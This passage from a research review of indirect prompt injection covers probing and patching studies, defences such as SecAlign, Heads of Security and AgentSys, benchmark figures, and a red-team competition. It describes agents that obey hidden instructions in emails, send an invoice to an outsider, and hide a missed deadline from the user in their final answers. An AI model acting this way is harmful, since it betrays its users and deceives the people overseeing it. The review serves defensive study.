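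In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model played a customer service agent, and the attacks were meant to make it abandon that role. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Patching had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it reversed compliance in about 90% of cases. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. In the other models the effect of patching also peaked late, between 63% and 91% of the way through the network. Wen and colleagues consider layer 24 a place where the decision can be changed, but not necessarily where the model first makes it.

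Those attacks were in the user's message. The team also tried 600 examples with the instruction inside retrieved content, as in an attack on an inbox. Patching reversed 43.3% of these, but so did a random vector of the same size. The experiment therefore does not show where in the model compliance with indirect injection arises.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied agents directly. In that paper, "role" means whether the user wants a command carried out or only wants the text containing it processed, which is slightly different from the label. The prompts contained the same command in both situations, with and without quotation marks. A probe could tell the two situations apart in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B even when formatting gave no useful clue, with AUROC scores of 0.924 and 0.918 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation).

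The next experiment used 100 pairs of requests, one for a weather tool and one for a calculator. The team replaced only the part of the hidden state that lies along the "role" direction d, the difference between the average states for instructions and for data. With h as the original state, h′ as the edited one and hᴰ as the state from the other request, the edit is

h′ = h + d dᵀ(hᴰ − h), where d has length 1.

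In Qwen-2.5-7B, swapping the role direction between paired requests never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it changed 82–98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. Replacing everything except that direction changed only 4–7%. Role information was therefore readable several layers before editing it had much effect. However, both requests in each pair came from the user and differed only in the tool they called for. Swapping a direction that represented only role should have changed little, so this direction probably carries other information too.

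Yu and colleagues also swapped whole hidden states between hijacked and resistant AgentDojo runs. Inserting the state from a hijacked run at layer 20 made 65.4% of previously resistant runs follow the attacker. The reverse swap reduced the attack's success rate in hijacked runs to 15.2%. This is better evidence that late layers matter for indirect injection than Wen and colleagues' experiment, although a whole state contains much more information than where an instruction came from.

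The attention heads in each layer determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Earlier studies found that some heads shift their attention from the user's request to an injected instruction. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate control for each head that adjusts how much it draws on untrusted text. Most heads learned to draw on it less, but a minority learned to draw on it more. When only the minority's controls were switched on, gpt-oss-20b flagged 28.2% of the injected instructions in a set of emails, compared with 11.0% for the unmodified model. Some heads therefore seem to help the model detect an attack, and hiding untrusted text from every head would prevent them from doing so.

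### Misreading the source, or obeying anyway

Ye and colleagues argue that the model obeys injected text because it mistakes the text for the user's. Edelman and colleagues found further support for this by asking open-weight models who had sent each part of a tool result. The models named the wrong sender only for injected text that had fooled them. But an injection can also influence how a model answers such a question, so the answer doesn't reliably show what the model represents internally.

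A rival explanation is that the model registers the injection and obeys it anyway. The main evidence comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. Just before each reply, the researchers used a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether the latest tool result contained an attack. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 AUROC on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were absent from their training data. The researchers then had another model rewrite injections until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The probes still scored 0.999 and 0.992, so the hidden states contained information about the attack even when the model was about to obey it.

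In their written reasoning, the models commonly either failed to mention the risk or mentioned it and carried on, as some models in the web survey did when they pointed out an injected instruction and then complied. Dong and colleagues then inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning on every turn. On a difficult set of AgentDojo attacks, this lowered the attack success rate from 47.2% to 3.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 65.6% to 54.3% for the smaller model and from 92.4% to 82.4% for the larger one.

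Dong and colleagues take this to mean that the models already had the necessary information but failed to use it. That seems plausible, but the warning also describes what to look for, so it may have supplied some of that information. The probe results are also inconclusive, because a hidden state can contain information that the model never uses.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gap in conflicts between system and user instructions in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, yet a probe could predict which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from basic features of the prompt. They acknowledge that a model that sometimes follows each side must represent the difference somewhere. More informatively, adding a fixed vector at layer 12 raised compliance with the system message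 from 13.2% to 53.0% without any change to the text. The conflicts were about matters such as whether to use bulleted or numbered lists, so the result may not carry over to attacks.

Both explanations can be partly right. A hidden state can represent that a sentence sounds like the user and also that a tool result contains an instruction. Researchers can test which of these the model's next action depends on by changing the information about the source inside the model without changing the text.

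Yu and colleagues came close to this test. They weakened the role direction in Qwen-2.5-7B while it worked on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and attacks still succeeded at close to the original rate of 34.6%. Weakening a different direction, calculated from the difference between hijacked and resistant runs, lowered the rate to 21.2%. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B. Weakening the role direction had cut attack success from 46% to 26% on simpler, constructed tasks, but this effect did not carry over to the more realistic ones.

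This suggests that misreading isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because Yu and colleagues calculated their role direction from commands inside user messages, while Ye and colleagues derived Userness from labels. Reducing Userness itself might work better.

The style of the attack probably matters too. When the injected text imitates the user, as it did in the tests on commercial models, a convincing explanation is that the model mistakes it for the user's words. The stranger's paragraph in the inbox openly addresses any assistant that reads it rather than imitating the user, so a model that obeys it may well have identified where the instruction came from.

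### Resistance to familiar attacks

Ye and colleagues also ask why models resist some attacks. A model might ignore an instruction because it recognises that a tool result has no authority, or because the instruction resembles attacks from its training. In the second case, an attacker can succeed by rewording the instruction. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation, pointing out that models from late 2025 scored almost perfectly on standard tests while skilled human attackers succeeded against them nearly every time.

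Shilov and colleagues measured a similar gap. They used InjecAgent, a fixed collection of injection attacks on agents, and also trained an attacking model to reword its injections through trial and error. The fixed attacks never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The reworded ones succeeded up to 97% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and up to 36% against GPT-5.6 Luna. This gap alone does not prove that the models had memorised attacks, because any imperfect defence will do worse against an attacker who keeps searching for weaknesses.

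Edelman and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to withstand misleading style and another to withstand imitation message boundaries. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, so it had learned more than a list of specific attacks. But neither had learned to rely on the real boundary markers. Training on imitation boundaries did not help against misleading style. Training on misleading style helped slightly against a few imitation boundaries, raising accuracy to 36.2%, but did not help against imitations of Qwen's own format.

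A small experiment suggests how this happens. Researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations, then taught it to ignore misleading content. Before this extra training, the model judged a message's role mainly from its content and resisted fake message boundaries. Afterwards it relied on boundaries but did not distinguish real ones from fake ones, so attacks using fake boundaries began to work. A developer who tested the model only with misleading content would have recorded an improvement.

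### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Early assistants had learned to follow instructions without learning whose to follow. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritize the more privileged source when instructions conflict. Developers have since adopted the idea widely, including OpenAI for gpt-oss.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions. Depending on the model, the system instruction was followed in 10% to 96% of conflicts. To measure the effect of the system role itself, they also tested the models with both instructions in the user message. Moving an instruction from the user message to the system message made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more likely, but made two Llama models 29 and 26 points less likely.

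Preference training targets injection more directly. In SecAlign, a widely studied version, each training example contains a user's instruction, a competing instruction in the untrusted data, and two possible answers, one following each instruction. Training makes the answer that follows the user more likely. Shilov and colleagues tested SecAlign on Llama-3.3-70B. SecAlign reduced the success rate of fixed AgentDojo attacks from 23.1% to 2.1%, but their attacking model still succeeded up to 82% of the time on InjecAgent.

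SecAlign also made the model worse at some ordinary tasks. When a prompt contained worked examples before the actual question, the model often answered one of the examples instead. With one worked example, its accuracy on school math problems fell from 93.7% to 2.0%. In one conversation, the model kept writing a Thai recipe after the user had asked a different question. The training data consisted of single exchanges, and the model had apparently learned to follow the first instruction and treat later ones as data. That rule works on the training examples, but it would make an assistant ignore legitimate follow-up requests.

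### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Some researchers change the model itself so that it receives the source of each token separately from the words. One method adds a learned signal to every token to mark its role. Another, ASIDE, rotates the vectors of untrusted tokens by 90 degrees, which an attacker can't change by choosing different words. The same word therefore enters the model differently depending on where it came from.

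Giving a model the source of a text does not guarantee that it will use that information well. When Shilov and colleagues applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the model largely lost the ability to make tool calls. It completed about 10% of AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. They had to adapt the method to a new model, so another implementation might do better. Edelman and colleagues note that the published tests of role signals and similar designs did not include text that imitates message boundaries.

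Heads of Security, Shilov and colleagues' own method, leaves the original model unchanged and trains only the controls on its attention heads. The software marks each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. A head normally gives each earlier token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The method changes the calculation to

aⱼ = softmaxⱼ(sⱼ + log σ(g)),

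where σ(g) is a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the head and on the two tokens' trust markings. Adding its logarithm to the score multiplies the token's weight by σ(g) before the weights are rescaled. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction. If σ(g) is 1 for the request and 0.1 for the injection, the shares become 91% and 9%. Another head can keep reading the untrusted text, which the model needs in order to summarise it.

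For Llama-3.3-70B, the method trains 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues trained both on the same examples, so the differences between the two methods cannot be due to the training data.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks, AgentDojo | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Success of strongest reworded attacks, InjecAgent | 99% | 82% | 1% |
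| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDyn | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test, with five worked examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The new method did much better against reworded attacks and kept the model's ability to learn from worked examples. But on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, the defended model completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended one, which would be a serious drawback in a real product. Attackers with full access to gpt-oss-20b's weights could still break the defence, though they needed roughly three times as much computing power to reach a 50% success rate as they did against the undefended model.

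Using Ye and colleagues' probes on gpt-oss-20b, the team found that the defended model identified tool output more accurately and that injected instructions had lower Userness. This fits the misreading explanation, but the method also changes how much attention the model pays to the injected text, so the improvement could come from either effect. The defended model seldom obeyed injected instructions, but in the email test it warned the user about only 3.1% of them, compared with 11.0% for the original model.

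The method also depends on the software marking trust correctly. Shilov and colleagues intend it for tasks where outside text is only material to read, such as summarising a page. If the office worker tells the assistant to do what Anna asks in her last email, the software has to mark that email as trusted before the assistant can follow it. Any injected text that Anna has pasted into the email becomes trusted too.

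## How following the instruction changes what the assistant does

Once the model treats the stranger's paragraph as an instruction, it writes one tool call to find the invoice and another to send it. Both look exactly like the calls the model would write if the office worker had asked for them.

### From tool call to action

The surrounding software checks each tool call before running it. It confirms that the tool exists and that the details have the right format, such as a valid email address in the recipient field. It may also check whether the user's account has permission to make the call. The inbox attack passes these checks because the address is valid and the worker is allowed to send invoices. The software then runs the call with the worker's credentials, and the mail server receives an ordinary request from the worker's account.

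A tool call does not record which text led the model to write it, so software that examines only the call can't determine whether it came from the worker's request or the stranger's email.

This makes the assistant a confused deputy, the term David C applied to language models. Norm Hardy described the standard example in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the compiler overwrote it.

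The compiler needed its authority for its own work, and users needed to name output files. The trouble arose when the compiler used its own authority to write to a file the user had chosen. A programmer can fix this by making the compiler open the output file with the user's permissions. An assistant has no such simple fix, because each tool call can depend on text from several people.

### Comparing the same request with and without injected text

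Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, define the change in behaviour by comparing two runs of the same request. At step k, the agent chooses an action aₖ, which is either a tool call or "stop". A tool call returns an observation yₖ. Leaving out the model's own reasoning, the trace of a run is

τ = ((a₁, y₁), (a₂, y₂), …).

Let τ be the trace when every tool result is clean, and τ′ the trace when one of them contains injected text. An indirect prompt injection has occurred if

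Δ(τ, τ′) > 0,

where Δ measures how far the actions or observations diverge. In the clean run of the inbox example, the agent lists the unread messages, reads them and stops. In the contaminated run, it also searches for the invoice and sends it before stopping.

Read literally, this definition is too broad, because the contaminated observation differs from the clean one even if the agent ignores the injected text. It makes more sense to compare only the actions. Models also choose their outputs partly at random, so two clean runs can differ, and a fair comparison needs many runs of each kind. Comparing only actions can still miss a false summary, because the agent writes its final answer after its last action and the tool calls may be exactly the same as in an honest run.

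Wen, Xiao and colleagues distinguish between control-flow manipulation, which changes the tools the agent calls, and data-flow manipulation, which changes the details it passes to them. In a data-flow attack, an agent paying a bill might call the same payment tool it would have called anyway, but with a different account number.

In ordinary use, nobody has a run without the injection to compare against. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, the tool results are probably steering it. The second run takes extra time and money, and the method would presumably also raise a false alarm when the user wanted the agent to follow instructions in an email.

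### Replaced tasks, extra actions and slanted answers

Injected text can make the assistant abandon the user's task for another one, as GPT-3 did when it followed an instruction in text it was supposed to translate. The user will probably notice, because the translation is missing.

In the inbox attack, the assistant completes the user's task but also takes an extra action. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that a combination of authorised actions can harm an agent's users even if none of the actions is harmful alone. Searching for an invoice and sending an email are both routine, so a rule that blocks unusual tools would stop neither.

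Extra actions are hardest to recognise when they resemble the task. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and an optional challenge. One version of the PDF also contained a problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Claude and Codex were each given the quiz and asked for complete worked answers. Both noticed something odd about the document but still solved the hidden problem, correctly. The problem fit the user's request, so a checker would have to know which problems the teacher meant to include to identify it as an intrusion. Two assistants and one quiz are not enough to show how common this is, but the same difficulty arises with any broad request, such as the open-ended email review that Stuckey warned about.

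Injected text can also slant the answer without changing any tool calls, so a check on tool calls would find nothing wrong. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, the assistant matched real features of the seller's product to the customer's needs, so each sentence of its recommendation could be true and pass a simple fact check. In replays of the conversations, matching the product correctly to the customer influenced customers' choices more than adding detail about the product. The seller's goal could also keep influencing longer conversations after customers objected, because the assistant adapted its reasons to their objections.

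### How often current models obey

Developers differ in how much they publish about whether their models obey injected text. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026. Anthropic had tested tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and reported how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

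Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives detailed results from prompt injection tests. Most of the tests come from the security company Gray Swan. Its benchmark reuses 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public competitions and that worked against several models. For coding and computer use, Gray Swan supplied Shade, an automated attacker that improves its injections through trial and error. The browser attacks came from testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguards in the last column are probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

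| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Scenarios and attempts | Success per attempt without these safeguards | Success per attempt with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 scenarios | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
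| Browser use | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

These rates range from under 0.1% to 57% for one product, so a single "obedience rate" is hard to interpret without knowing how it was tested. Gray Swan trained the coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk being detected with every attempt. The high figures are therefore best read as stress-test results.

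The coding figures also cover more than one model. When a classifier detects hacking-related content, the software passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in 2,826 such requests with the stronger attacker. The safeguard against hacking misuse may therefore have exposed users to a model that was easier to hijack, but the classifier selects requests by their content, so the ones left for Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, 0.06% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

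The benchmark also allows a rough comparison between companies. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases and against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, in 9.2%. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan ran the other models through their public services, which may have had such safeguards.

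Results on this benchmark also depend on its version. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes earlier results in which Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8%.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones in OpenAI's own evaluation. That leaves about 29 failures per 1,000 indirect attempts. That failure rate is not comparable with Gray Swan's because the attacks differ. OpenAI has cautioned against relying on standard tests. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness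 evaluations, and presents an automated attacker trained through self-play to find new weaknesses. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also presents an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates individual variables.

There is less evidence on Google's latest models. PromptArmor, a security company, calls its *FrontierBreach* the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, other benchmarks have become too easy for that model, though PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the comparison.

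Anthropic's newer models probably resist prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic has also replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Gray Swan's scenarios test for irreversible harms such as stolen data, destroyed files and unwanted payments, so a model could score perfectly on them and still recommend the wrong product because of a seller's hidden text.

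### How a small rate accumulates

An attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. Even a rate this low therefore matters when an attacker can send email for free.

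Real attempts are not independent, though, and the table shows that published results are well below what the formula predicts from the average success rate per attempt. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from the Fable 5.1 system card.

| Test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Observed |
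|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% (11 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser, without safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% (10 of 110 scenarios) |

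The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in half of all scenarios and work 1% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 0.5%, but even with 1,000 attempts per scenario, attacks would succeed in only about half of the scenarios.

Attempts can also be too similar to count as separate tries. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) warns that a large collection of test attacks may repeat the same attack many times. If a model has learned to ignore one version, it will probably ignore the others. But an attacker who learns from each failure can raise p with later attempts, in which case the formula may underestimate the danger.

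If an attacker sends one email to 1,000 people and the success rate is 0.5%, an average of five attacks will succeed, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the recipients use the same assistant with the same settings, one well-chosen message might work on a large share of them, while most messages work on nobody.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Developers can't yet rely on a model to ignore every injection, so some try to design the software so that following one has little effect. One approach is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Using only the user's request, the model writes out steps such as "list unread messages, read them, write a summary". The software then refuses any tool call that isn't in the plan. An instruction injected into a message can't add a search or an email, even if the model tries to follow it.

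Requiring an agent to list its steps in advance makes it less flexible. An agent asked to find out why a program crashes can't do this, because each step depends on what it has found so far. Wen, Xiao and colleagues describe several designs that relax the rule. IPIGuard lets the plan grow during the task, but only by adding tools that read information. DRIFT permits other new tool calls if a separate validator approves them. This makes more tasks possible, but an attacker can try to fool the validator.

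A fixed plan also does not protect the details inside each step. If the plan is to read an invoice and pay the account it names, injected text can still change the account number. In the inbox example, injected text can still make the summary false.

Other designs keep untrusted data away from the model that chooses actions. In CaMeL, one model reads outside content but has no tools, while a second model has the tools and receives only structured summaries that must pass a policy check. F-Secure and RTBAS instead label information as it moves through the system and block privileged actions that outside data triggered. This resembles the privilege-dropping rule David C favours.

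AgentSys, by Wen, Xiao and colleagues, gives each tool call to a separate worker agent with its own context. The main agent specifies what it needs, and the worker can return only values in a set format. The worker might return a sender, a date and an amount from an email, but the full email never reaches the main agent.

This seems to help because injected text that arrives early stays in the context for every later decision. When the team tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo tasks with four steps, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time if the injected text arrived at the first step, 15.38% at the second, 5.88% at the third and never at the fourth. The drop is large, though differences between the tasks may account for some of it.

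Separate contexts alone held the attack success rate to 2.19%, and adding a validator and a tool for cleaning suspicious content reduced it to 0.78%. AgentSys completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% for the undefended agent, so on this benchmark the protection did not make the agent less useful. The team argues that a shorter, cleaner context also helps the agent make decisions. But the protection depends on the format. An instruction can fit in a summary field but not in a date field, and a false account number in the right format can pass as easily as a true one.

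### Asking the user to approve

The software can also pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. The office worker asked only for a summary, and would probably refuse a request to send an invoice to an unfamiliar address. The confirmation message has to show the actual recipient and attachment, because "Allow the assistant to send an email?" would not give the worker enough information to decide.

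Each approval request interrupts the user, and a person who has approved fifty harmless actions may not read the fifty-first. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) mentions research linking approval prompts to this kind of fatigue. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and outgoing mail, reduces interruptions but leaves smaller actions unchecked, and as Chu points out, harmless steps can combine into a harmful sequence. Limits on where the assistant can send data work without the user's attention, but they restrict the damage without correcting the assistant's choice of action.

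Anthropic now relies less on the user for this. Its "auto mode", the default in Claude Code, combines the injection probes with a classifier that checks the tool calls themselves. This combination stopped all 1,100 browser attacks on Fable 5.1, including the 29 that had succeeded without safeguards. But the attacks came from earlier tests against Opus 4.7, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the classifier. The classifier also has to determine whether the user wanted an action that looks like part of the task, which is the same problem as in Howard's quiz.

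## Why the change raises no error

As the assistant sends the invoice, several things could still alert the office worker: a program error, a format check, a permission check, a refusal by the model, the assistant's final answer, or the worker's own suspicion. In a successful attack, usually none of them does. Every part of the system works as designed, but none is designed to compare the action with what the worker wanted.

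### Errors, formats and permissions

A program raises an exception when it cannot carry out an instruction, for example because a file is missing or a server does not answer. In the inbox attack, the search tool finds the invoice and the mail server accepts the message, so no exception occurs. Server monitoring software mostly counts failed and slow requests, and the attack produces neither. It would show up there only by accident, for instance if the stranger's address no longer existed and the message bounced.

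The format check accepts any well-formed email address. The tool's definition has to allow every email the worker might send, so it cannot exclude an address just because the worker would have objected to it.

Permissions are just as broad, and the permission check ignores that the worker asked only for a summary today. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) points out that the messages and tool calls in such an attack use permissions the agent already has. An intruder with a stolen password may reveal themselves by logging in from a new device or trying to open files the account can't reach, but in the inbox attack the login and account are the worker's own.

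### Why the model does not refuse

Developers train models to refuse requests mainly based on their content. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests, including requests for malware. The model refused 90.3% of the time. A request to forward an invoice would not belong in that test, because its content looks harmless.

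The only basis for refusing the stranger's paragraph is its source, which, as Wang and colleagues note, has no right to redefine the user's task. A model that confuses the roles, or that identifies the source but doesn't use that information, has no basis for refusing.

Injected text can also claim that the user has already approved the action. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The audit covered general behaviour, so it does not show how Mythos 5.1 treats such claims in an email, where the weakness would also matter.

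### The missing record of what the user wanted

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) illustrates why checking the incoming text isn't enough. One user asks for a summary of pending legal emails. Another asks the assistant to review legal correspondence and confirm receipt of finalised contracts. Replying to the same email would be right for the second user but wrong for the first. Classifiers that look for injections in the email performed close to chance when two versions of a professional message differed in a single clause. To judge the message correctly, they would have needed to compare it with the task the user had delegated.

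The user's request is in the context window, but the software can't use it to check what the model does, because the model is the only component that interprets the request, and the attacker has influenced the model. The request is also incomplete. "Summarise my unread messages" doesn't mention invoices, and people expect an assistant to take some small steps they didn't spell out.

The history of tool calls does not show whose text prompted each call. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) adds that anyone checking whether an agent had the right to act must rely on a record that the agent largely produced itself. The paper proposes a "code of conduct" that ties actions to recorded reasons. For instance, an agent that runs experiments could commit a code change only if it had linked the change to a hypothesis formed beforehand.

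A similar rule for the inbox might allow outgoing mail only when the user had asked for a message to that recipient. The stranger's request would then fail with an error, but like a fixed plan, the rule would also block a user's request to "reply to anyone who needs an answer today".

### A competition that required a clean answer

Most tests count an attack as successful as soon as the agent takes the harmful action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) also checks for concealment, meaning that the answer the user sees shows no sign of the attack. The paper reports on a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI companies helped design the competition or analyze the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against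 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task. The participant could write text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. The agent then worked until it next answered the user.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the target action, for example by comparing its tool call with the expected one. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealment. Some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done.

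The organisers checked both the agent's action and its answer in 32 of the 41 scenarios, only the action in seven, and only the answer in two. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attack counted only if the agent both performed the action and hid it, but this holds only for the 32 scenarios with both checks. The 8,648 successes therefore probably include some in which nobody checked what the user would have seen.

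### The missed deadline

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a contract deadline that will cost the user money if they miss it, and what looks like a marketing email, which carries the injected text.

The user gets a summary of the inbox that doesn't mention the deadline. The assistant has also marked the message about it as read, so the user won't find it among the unread mail. If they see the message later, they might assume they had already dealt with it.

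Marking a message as read is a valid tool call that people routinely leave to an email assistant, and its content gives a model no reason to refuse. The invoice attack leaves a copy in the sent mail folder, whereas this attack sends no data out of the account and leaves the deadline message in the inbox. Every sentence of the summary can be true, and a user who reads only the summary would have to know about the deadline already to notice that it is missing.

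### Results by model and setting

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. These rates exclude four pilot scenarios. Participants succeeded at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 of them against Opus 4.5.

| Setting | Scenarios, including pilots | Attack success rate |
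|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as email and shopping | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks worked least often in coding because those scenarios came from real coding sessions and so more closely resembled the models' safety training. The ranking of the settings varies between models. Attacks worked more often in computer use than in tool use for both Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% and 8.9%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1% and 0.6%).

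The participants knew more than real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker may not even know which tools the assistant has. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn.

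But the rates are averages over every attempt, including those by beginners, so a skilled attacker might succeed more often. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

Anthropic and Gray Swan both had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, while Gray Swan sells monitoring for AI agents. However, participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the ranking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasizes the sharp differences between models, but CAISI helped with the methods of analysis and used the same data.

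Newer models have since replaced the ones in the competition. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On the later benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the tool-use cases. Models now obey injected instructions less often, but these figures don't measure how many of the remaining successes a user could have noticed.

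### Taking the action and keeping the answer clean

The success rate in the competition is the product of two quantities:

P(success) = P(action) × P(clean answer | action).

The second factor is the share of attacks that passed the check on the answer, counting only attacks in which the model took the action. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the factors were about 16% and 53%, which multiply to about 8.5%. For the Claude models, Dziemian and colleagues give the overall rate and the second factor, so the first factor is the overall rate divided by the second.

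| Model | Attempts in which it took the action | Share of those with an answer that passed | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3.1% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
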